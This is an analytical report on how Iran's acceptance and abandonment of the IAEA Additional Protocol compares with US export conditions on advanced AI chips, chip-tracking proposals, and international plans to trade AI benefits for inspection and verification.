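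By February 2006 the IAEA had accounted for all the nuclear material Iran had declared, but could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared material. It warned that reaching this conclusion takes a long time even with a Protocol in force, and would take longer in Iran because of its past concealment. It also wanted to interview officials and see purchasing records, which went beyond what the Protocol requires. This partly supports Brazil's worry that one condition leads to another, although Iran's record gave the inspectors good reason to ask.

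In January 2006 Iran restarted enrichment research that it had suspended during the talks. On 4 February the IAEA's Board called on Iran to ratify the Protocol and had ElBaradei report the case to the UN Security Council. Two days later Iran told the IAEA that it would follow only its ordinary safeguards agreement, and asked the agency to remove any seals and cameras that the agreement did not require. In a letter published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Iran said its voluntary steps had rested on confidence in the European negotiators.

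Iran had probably accepted the Protocol partly to avoid being referred to the Security Council, so the Board lost much of its influence once it made the referral. The Council then imposed sanctions, but Iran did not apply the Protocol again for nearly ten years.

### Provisional application under the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and much closer monitoring, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, which allowed the sanctions relief to begin, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Iran began applying the Protocol provisionally the same day.

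Article 17 of the Model Protocol lets a state declare that it will apply the Protocol before completing ratification. The state sends the same declarations and accepts the same visits as any other state applying the Protocol. The IAEA counts such states with those whose Protocols are in force, according to a footnote in its *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). The main difference is that a state can end provisional application much more easily than it can leave a Protocol in force, which is a lasting legal obligation. Iran ended provisional application with a letter and eight days' notice.

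The deal put off ratification until October 2023, or until the IAEA drew its broader conclusion about Iran if that came sooner. Iran's government would then ask parliament to ratify the Protocol, and the American administration would ask Congress to end sanctions that the president had only waived. Both steps were hard to reverse, and neither government could promise them because each needed a legislature's approval. The negotiators probably delayed them so that each side could see whether the other kept its word before giving up its means of retaliation.

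The deal set no end date for the Protocol, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran and the Additional Protocol* (2015). Inspectors would therefore have kept their wider access after other parts of the deal expired.

### What the inspectors gained

*IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* (Davenport, 2020) reports that inspectors made 149 complementary access visits worldwide in 2019, 33 of them in Iran. Iran thus received more than a fifth of the visits, although 131 states were applying both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. It again received about a fifth of the 161 visits in 2020, according to *Bloomberg claims nuclear watchdog carried out three inspections a month* (YJC, 2021), an Iranian report of Bloomberg's figures.

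Ordinary inspections were far more numerous. The IAEA carried out 385 in Iran in 2018 and 432 in 2019, when it spent 20.4 million euros on safeguards and on monitoring the deal. The deal itself provided for much of the monitoring at enrichment plants, including instruments that measured enrichment continuously. The Protocol mattered most for places where Iran had declared no nuclear material.

In early 2020 the IAEA had questions about three such places. It suspected that Iran had processed uranium ore at one of them in 2003, and had used nuclear material and tested conventional explosives at another, according to the European Leadership Network, a London research group. Iran refused access for months. In a note that Iran Watch reproduces, Iran argued that requests for access must have clear legal reasons and that accepting the IAEA's requests would set a bad precedent. The two sides reached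 an agreement in August, and by November inspectors had made complementary access visits to two undeclared locations, according to the IAEA (2020). Without the Protocol, the IAEA would have had to ask for a special inspection.

Iran had not yet received the broader conclusion. In its report for 2019, the IAEA listed Iran among 62 states with a Protocol where the agency had not finished checking for undeclared nuclear work.

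### The relief ends, then the access

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal and reimpose sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. Iran waited a year before beginning to cut back its own commitments. It cited paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal, which allowed it to treat the return of sanctions, or an unresolved complaint about another party, as grounds to stop meeting them. It still applied the Protocol, but in May 2020 its ambassador to the IAEA, Kazem Gharibabadi, warned that cooperation was "not the only option".

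In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop the voluntary measures. According to the Arms Control Association, the law aimed to make Washington waive sanctions more quickly. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that Iran told the agency on 15 February 2021 that it would stop applying the Protocol and seven other measures on 23 February.

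Grossi, who had become director general in 2019, objected on legal grounds to one item on the list, Code 3.1, a rule attached to Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement that requires early notice of new nuclear plants. He replied that Iran could not change the rule unilaterally, but made no such claim about the Protocol.

He had already warned Iran that without the Protocol and the deal's other measures, the Agency might be unable to keep giving factual reports on Iran's nuclear programme (IAEA, 2021). The loss was clearest for centrifuges, because Iran also ended monitoring of the workshops that made their parts. Inspectors could still count the machines in declared enrichment halls but could no longer check how many others Iran was making.

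On 21 February Grossi negotiated a temporary arrangement under which ordinary inspections would continue and Iran would keep monitoring records for up to three months. Gharibabadi said Iran would hand over the records if the United States lifted its sanctions in full and delete them otherwise, according to Iran Watch's *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol*. The sanctions remained in place, and Iran has not applied the Protocol since.

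When the sanctions came back, the deal gave Iran no strong means of responding except to withhold its own compliance. Iran could not recover the trade it had lost, whereas the United States can demand its exports back from the Emirates. The inspectors' access therefore became something to bargain with. Iran probably kept the Protocol as long as it did because it hoped to regain the sanctions relief, or at least to keep European support.

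Ratification might have made the IAEA's access more durable but would not have guaranteed it, since Iran stopped following Code 3.1, which the IAEA considered binding, when it stopped applying the Protocol.

### The charge that inspections help attackers

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the war by bombing the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law that President Masoud Pezeshkian approved on 2 July. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear sites. By November inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power reactor but not to the bombed plants.

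Iran first complained about the IAEA's reports. Shortly before the Israeli attack, the Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, drawing on a report by Grossi. Esmaeil Baqaei, a foreign ministry spokesman, accused Grossi of making the Agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression", according to TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*. Baqaei meant that the IAEA had given Israel a pretext, and he did not say that information from inspections had guided the bombs.

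By late 2026 Iran was making that charge as well. Mohammad Eslami, head of its atomic energy organisation, said Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The government's fuller argument, set out in the Iranian outlet ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, is that the United States can see what inspectors find and might use it to choose new targets. Gharibabadi, now deputy foreign minister, said the requests to visit bombed plants were "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry", according to Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026).

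The public evidence that inspection data was used to choose the targets is weak. In June 2025 Iranian media described documents that they said Iran had obtained inside Israel. The documents reportedly alleged that Grossi had worked with Israel's envoy to the IAEA since 2016 to discredit Iran's programme (Euronews reported the claim in Arabic). No independent body is known to have confirmed them. Grossi was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna in 2016, so contact with another ambassador would have been normal. Even by the Iranian media's account, the documents concern Iran's reputation, not targets. Attackers also didn't need an inspector to find Natanz, because the IAEA had discussed it in published reports for two decades.

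The more general worry is reasonable. The IAEA sends its confidential reports on Iran to member governments, including the United States, and journalists often obtain them. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked under cover with the UN teams searching Iraq for banned weapons, though those teams were separate from the IAEA's. The US military evidently wanted more information on Iran's nuclear programme in November 2026, when it offered 20 million dollars for it.

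The suspicion that inspections would help assess bomb damage is the hardest to answer. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to bomb grade. If inspectors found it intact, their report would reassure other governments that Iran had not diverted it, but the United States would also learn what its bombs had missed. The IAEA cannot report to its Board without informing the United States, which is a member.

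The IAEA did not immediately respond to Eslami, though it has generally insisted that it is independent and neutral. In its November report, it acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" and proposed gradual steps towards inspection, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. It also said that it could no longer rule out diversion of Iran's *declared* material. Ruling this out is the most basic assurance that ordinary safeguards provide. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the attacks prevented an inspection due the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

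Iran refuses inspections to gain concessions as well as to protect itself from attack. In June 2026 Gharibabadi said that inspections of the bombed plants could resume only once sanctions ended, according to the Turkish news site Haberler (2026). Iran also resisted requests to visit undeclared places in 2020, before any of these strikes. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive matters.

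### A separate reason to refuse

Iran had not applied the Protocol for more than four years when the first bombs fell, so its recent complaints are mostly about ordinary inspections. But the fear that inspections could help an attacker applies more strongly to the Protocol. Its declarations cover every building on a nuclear site and the location of centrifuge workshops, so a government that expects an attack could see the declarations as a list of targets. Managed access does little to address this fear, which differs from Brazil's fear for its industrial secrets, because covering a machine does not hide the building around it.

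There is little sign so far that other governments have drawn the same lesson. In November 2026 Russia and China joined Iran in telling the Board that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Neither gives inspectors physical access under its own Protocol, so they had little at stake in supporting a partner. In September Russia, China and Niger had voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council, while 23 states voted in favour and eight abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

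Brazil and Saudi Arabia gave mainly other reasons for their objections at the 2026 review conference. Guinea and Somalia, whose Protocols took effect that year, have no nuclear industry that would be a target for bombing. The lesson would matter most to the few states that have both advanced nuclear plants and a powerful enemy.

Such a state would be hard to persuade with trade or sanctions relief. A supplier can restore a benefit it has withdrawn, but Iran, Russia and China now ask for credible assurances that there will be no further attacks. The IAEA can't give those assurances, and neither can a seller of reactors or uranium unless it is also the country that might attack.

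## Conditions placed on the supply of advanced AI chips

The closest parallel in AI to the Protocol condition is the set of terms the United States attaches to exports of advanced chips. Developers need thousands of these chips to train the most capable AI models, and many more to run those models for users. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the chips sold on the open market, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them.

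The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for advanced AI chips. The rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. They also cover later resale, so a company in Dubai can break American law by reselling a chip it bought legally. This reach gives Washington more power over buyers than any seller of uranium has. BIS has rewritten the terms several times since January 2025.

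### The tiers of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration published a framework that extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy with few limits, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and most others faced caps on quantity. A data centre could apply for an approved status that would avoid many of these restrictions. It would then have had to report to BIS, admit American officials for checks and meet security standards, and BIS could withdraw the status if it broke the terms. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), most duties were to begin on 15 May 2025 and the security standards in January 2026.

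The framework never took effect in practice. In May 2025, after protests from the industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group failed to agree on a general rule because any member could block it, whereas the US government could impose the chip rule alone but dropped it when its partners and its own companies objected.

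BIS went back to its older rules. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that about 40 countries needed licences. Companies headquartered in China needed licences everywhere, and in May 2026 BIS confirmed that it would enforce this outside China too, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026).

### Approved names in the Emirates

The United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati AI company G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department described only in general terms.

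In July 2026 BIS gave the Emirates a more permanent arrangement, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Advanced chips may now go there without a licence, but only if the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and five other American companies, along with their subsidiaries. It also covers Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list too, but their approval lapses on 6 April 2027. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), they must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again.

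Other Emirati companies can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce considers the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and decides within 30 days. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls this process undefined, so an applicant can't know what it will have to disclose. The rule does not schedule visits to data centres. An American export control officer stationed in the Emirates works with local authorities to watch for diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of chips to users whom the United States has barred. Approved companies must still follow American bans on particular users and uses. BIS can remove a company by amending the list.

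Any NPT member can sign the Protocol, as the Emirates did, but the chip terms depend much more on Washington's opinion of the buyer. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the upgrade to the country's military partnership with the United States and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule also mentions more than a trillion dollars of Emirati investment. It gave Saudi Arabia nothing comparable.

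### Sales to China

Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse any licence to send advanced chips to China. It now considers applications one by one for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which was by then a generation behind the company's best. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must certify or supply the following:

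- evidence that the computing power of that model going to China will be at most half of what American customers have received
- that the sale will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need
- that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons
- how the buyer screens its own customers and secures its building
- a list of the buyer's intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places

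If the buyer rents out computing power, it must also promise not to transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the chips to anyone it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips in the United States to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter stated. The test provides no information about the buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule gives its officials no right to enter a Chinese data centre. Most of what BIS knows about the buyer therefore comes from the buyer through the exporter, which has an interest in making the sale.

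BIS can disqualify a laboratory, and the laboratory's clients then lose the easier terms until they find another laboratory. An exporter that certifies something false breaks American law. The Chinese buyer mainly risks losing future supply.

The first two items on the list keep American companies first in the queue and preserve their lead, and have nothing to do with how the buyer might use the chips. No nuclear supplier in the earlier cases used the Protocol to help its own industry in this way, though Brazil has long suspected that suppliers would like to.

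### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, reverses that advice for large customers.

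A supplier now needs a licence to ship covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

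Suppose a Spanish company runs two linked data centres and rents 400 H200s at each to a firm based in Shanghai. Neither site reaches the limit, but BIS counts linked sites together, which puts the firm at 800 chips. The Spanish company's suppliers therefore need a licence to send it more. If the Spanish company already had the chips when it took on the customer, it must get the licence itself. A smaller centre that rented the same firm 700 of its 1,000 chips would stay under the limit but probably still need a licence. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS maintains that its older rules already cover a data centre where such a firm has more than half the computing power.

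The supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. Lawyers differ slightly on what happens if the data centre refuses to provide this information. Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Either way, a data centre that keeps its customers secret is unlikely to get chips. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

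The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the shipments are reported. Katten says the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter must report. Brazil's refusal to accept the Additional Protocol appears unrelated to its place on the list.

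BIS also threatens governments that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export rules. This part of its policy most resembles the nuclear condition, because it holds a state responsible for what happens on its territory. But BIS has published no standard that a government could meet to be removed from the list, whereas a state that wants to satisfy Australia knows it must sign an Additional Protocol.

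Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two figures is a reasonable check, because a centre that imports thousands of chips but uses little electricity has probably sent some of them elsewhere.

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and companies may contest the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress has not passed the bill.

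### How a chip could report its location

All these rules depend on the chips staying where the seller sent them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make chipmakers track the location of advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). The bill allows several methods, including audits at the buyer's site, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chips.

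The signal method uses the speed of light to work out how far away a chip could be. A server at a known address sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometres through cable in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within six milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

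A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A late or missing reply is weaker evidence that the chip has been moved, because a slow network or an unplugged machine can also cause it, and someone would still have to inspect the site. The method also fails if anyone extracts the secret key from the chip.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has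 not confirmed his account.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) partly supports Foster. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips, and confirmed that the tool could show which country the chips were in. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that signals were also the cheapest of the methods. This makes the claim of infeasibility hard to believe, though a tool that customers install willingly is easier to build than one that must survive tampering.

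The on-site audits in the Chip Security Act are weaker than inspections under the Additional Protocol. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls only for "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows the audit date can move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and the Protocol allows visits at very short notice for this reason. The Commerce Department would choose among the bill's methods, so it might not require audits at all. It would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

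The bill had not become law by 3 December 2026. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them.

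Support for bills to restrict chip sales grew in November, when Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, became a political scandal. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed for alleged chip smuggling to China, and the company says it complies with export law. The head of an advocacy group that follows the bills estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of them would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

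### China's suspicion and Nvidia's objections

China objected to tracking before any law required it. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip designed to meet American limits on sales to China. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or hidden off-switches, and argued that adding them would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

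The suspicion of a back door in the H20 was not absurd, though nobody has published evidence of one. The Chip Security Act would reveal where a chip is without letting anyone disable it, but Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027, under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect. Whoever issued those licences could in effect turn the chips off. A Chinese buyer that accepted location reports in 2026 could be asked to accept licence checks a year later, much as Brazil feared that one nuclear condition would lead to the next.

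After the summons, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips and steered them towards domestic ones, such as Huawei's. American conditions were only one cause. China had wanted its own chip industry for years, and the United States had been restricting sales since October 2022, so Chinese companies already had reason to doubt their supply. Brazil's navy came to doubt its supply of enriched uranium in the 1970s and built its own centrifuges. When BIS eased the rules for the H200, sales still depended on Chinese willingness to buy.

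Nvidia argues more broadly that smuggling hardly matters. In October 2026 it said that the authorities and the press had found only an "insignificant" amount of diversion, tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. But the amount found is a poor measure of the total, since nobody can yet check where most exported chips are. Nvidia also has an interest in this conclusion, because tracking chips would add costs and could shrink its market.

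### Pax Silica and the "trusted" countries

The United States also offers friendly countries membership in Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Argentina joined in June 2026, when its ambassador in Washington signed a joint statement with the United States.

elDiarioAR's *Argentina suscribió en EE.UU. a acuerdo sobre inteligencia artificial* lists broad commitments, mostly about growth. The two governments promise regulation that favours innovation, joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, easier flows of venture capital, and partnerships to build data centres. They also plan to cooperate on access to AI processors. None of the commitments requires Argentina to admit inspectors, report its chips or verify anything. The text calls the partners the world's oldest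 and largest democracies, which fits the United States and India much better than Argentina, so Washington probably reuses a standard document.

Argentina, which has never accepted the Additional Protocol, thus became a "trusted" partner in AI without any comparable condition. The practical value of this status is less clear, since joining the coalition evidently does not exempt a country from the export rules. Singapore signed the founding declaration in December 2025, and eleven months later BIS put it among the five countries with a high risk of diversion. Israel also signed, but Holland & Knight reports that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November rule, and that those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

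### No outside inspector

The Protocol is meant to reveal whether a buyer is secretly working towards a bomb, while the chip rules mostly address whether the buyer will let someone else use the chips. An approved company in the Emirates must keep the chips from barred users, but the July rule does not require it to show what kind of AI it trains with them.

No international body checks compliance with the chip rules. Exporters question data centres, data centres question their customers, a private laboratory tests the chips, and BIS reviews the paperwork. The information goes to the government of the United States, where the leading chip designers and several of the largest cloud companies are based. Managed access lets a state protect its secrets from IAEA inspectors, who work for an agency that owes duties to all its members. The chip rules give no such protection to a data centre in Brazil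 that hands over its customer list. A buyer that thinks BIS has misjudged it also has no equivalent of the IAEA's Board, where governments other than the supplier's have a vote. Some researchers have proposed an international bargain that would create such a body.

The duties fall only on the buyer. Australia accepts the inspections it requires of its uranium customers, but the United States does not promise to let chip buyers inspect its own data centres. BIS can also change its rules without the buyer's consent, and did so three times in 2026, whereas neither party to an Additional Protocol in force can change it without the other's consent.

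## Proposals to exchange AI benefits for inspection

Under these proposals, the countries that lead in AI would share some of its benefits, such as computing power, access to models or money, with countries that follow common safety rules and let outsiders check that they do. President Eisenhower proposed a similar exchange for nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, which led to the creation of the IAEA. Most of the AI proposals openly draw on that history, but no government has put one into practice.

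### The plans of 2023 and 2024

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Governments would agree on minimum safety standards, each country's regulator would inspect its AI developers, and the organisation would check that the regulator was doing its job. Certified countries would refuse imports from uncertified ones if the goods were made using AI, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

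Sanctions often fail because each country would rather leave the cost to others. The plan could avoid this by denying a certificate to any country that did not apply the trade bans itself. That country would then lose access to the whole certified market.

Unlike in the IAEA's system, national regulators would deal with the companies, which would keep foreign inspectors away from developers' secrets. A country without the expertise could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Trager and colleagues wrote less about benefits, though they wanted the organisation or a separate body to share safe AI technology. They left out military and intelligence systems, where they expected slower progress.

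*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a plan put forward a year later, gives benefits a much larger role. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, wanted the United States and its democratic allies to found a group open to most countries willing to keep its rules. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems, and the members that profited most would owe benefits to the rest. Each recipient could choose among subsidised models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. To check compliance, a central organisation would send inspectors, members would assess one another, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

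In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an inspection agency and a treaty modelled on their nuclear counterparts. The treaty, which he called a "Secure Chips Agreement", would cover only the most advanced chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

These plans had little direct effect. Trager and colleagues wanted a world summit to set milestones, and governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of the summit. Britain held a summit in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but none created such a body. The United States acted alone in using its control over chips. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment advised it to use chips to "cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". The 2026 arrangement with the United Arab Emirates fits that description, though it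 involves no international inspector.

### Proposals since 2025

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues sorted the possible benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits or taxes. They saw a case for making access conditional on joining safety agreements, because a country with a small AI industry might otherwise ignore common rules in the hope of catching up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, likewise treats benefit sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI.

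Dennis and colleagues also explained how the exchange could go wrong. A government could restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share AI systems, wait until the recipient's public services depended on them, and then threaten to withdraw the systems. They cited the NPT as a case in which countries accepted restrictions for everyone's safety and were left with a lasting inequality.

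Later proposals give more weight to recipients' interests. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of income, transfer of technology and control of dangerous capabilities in a single scheme. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) asked the G7 governments for "enforceable guarantees" of lasting access to computing power, data and models. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) sets out a plan for the UN that would link shared testing of advanced models to fairer access in one agreement, with annexes that governments could negotiate separately.

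The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) argues that binding rules on extreme risks will win broad support only if the same agreement includes access to AI. Each country would keep full discretion over the rest of its AI policy. The benefits would include shared regional computing and help with open models, which anyone can download and adapt. ICT4Peace cites Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, as an example.

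The choice of benefit determines how much pressure the supplier can apply later. O'Keefe worried that a country could accept shared chips and models, then leave the agreement and keep them. A supplier that shares this worry will prefer benefits it can switch off, such as access to a model over the internet, while a recipient that fears coercion will prefer chips in its own building and models it has downloaded. An open model suits the recipient best, but a country that already has the model would lose little if it were expelled.

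### What inspectors would need to see

Counting chips is an AI inspector's best substitute for weighing uranium. Trager and colleagues suggested an ownership registry in which each chip has a unique number. Inspectors could compare the registry with the machines at a site and with the site's electricity use. These checks reveal the site's size and how busy it is, but little else that a company would want to hide. They do not show what the chips are calculating.

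Inspectors would need training records to enforce some restrictions on AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement meant to stop AI from automating AI research. The agreement could require that computer code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and that the finished model score below a set level on tests of research ability. Checking the code limit means examining the data, which may be a developer's most valuable secret after the model itself.

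Cryptography could limit the exposure. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and they could give inspectors a fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes and can't be used to rebuild the file. Inspectors would later pick one interval at random and have a sealed machine at the developer's site repeat that part of the training. If the result matched the next fingerprint, they would know that this part of the record was true without having seen the data or the model. An exact match is hard to get, however, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips. The method also tests only the training that the developer has declared, so inspectors would still have to keep track of the chips to detect secret runs at other sites.

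Chips could instead check the computations they run and report only whether these followed the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an international body that would certify compliance in this way and send auditors if somebody disputed the result. It also describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for a UN agency, which the United States and China would begin negotiating immediately and set up by 2028. Reliable chips of this kind do not exist yet. Dennis and colleagues thought the hardware needed substantial further research, and O'Keefe did not know whether it would withstand a well-funded attacker. For now, a cloud provider could sort its customers' work into broad types and flag anything that looked like training a large model.

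The last step is to test the finished model. Inspectors can send it questions while the developer keeps the weights. But hidden abilities may appear only after further training, which requires much closer access. Even with that access, tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

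*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI inspection with nuclear inspection, which relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring radiation. Methods for looking inside an AI model are not mature enough to give evidence that experts would generally accept.

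Inspection may also become harder with time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled an agreement between two rival powers to pause advanced AI. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, so the other country has less time to notice and respond. More monitoring can make up for this until its cost to one side exceeds what that side gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. If the two sides also do equal amounts of safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. These durations depend on invented inputs, but the reasoning applies to any inspection system that allows a fixed time to respond.

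### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear buyers who dislike a supplier's conditions can appeal to Article IV of the NPT, but no treaty gives countries a similar right to AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* makes the closest claim by invoking the internationally recognised right to share in the benefits of scientific progress, but that right doesn't oblige any government to export chips. Without a treaty right to AI, conditions are easier to defend, since a supplier that demands inspection is not adding a requirement to something it has already promised. However, a country that accepts inspection also has no general promise to appeal to if the supplier stops delivering, so it would need guarantees of the kind Bioni and colleagues want.

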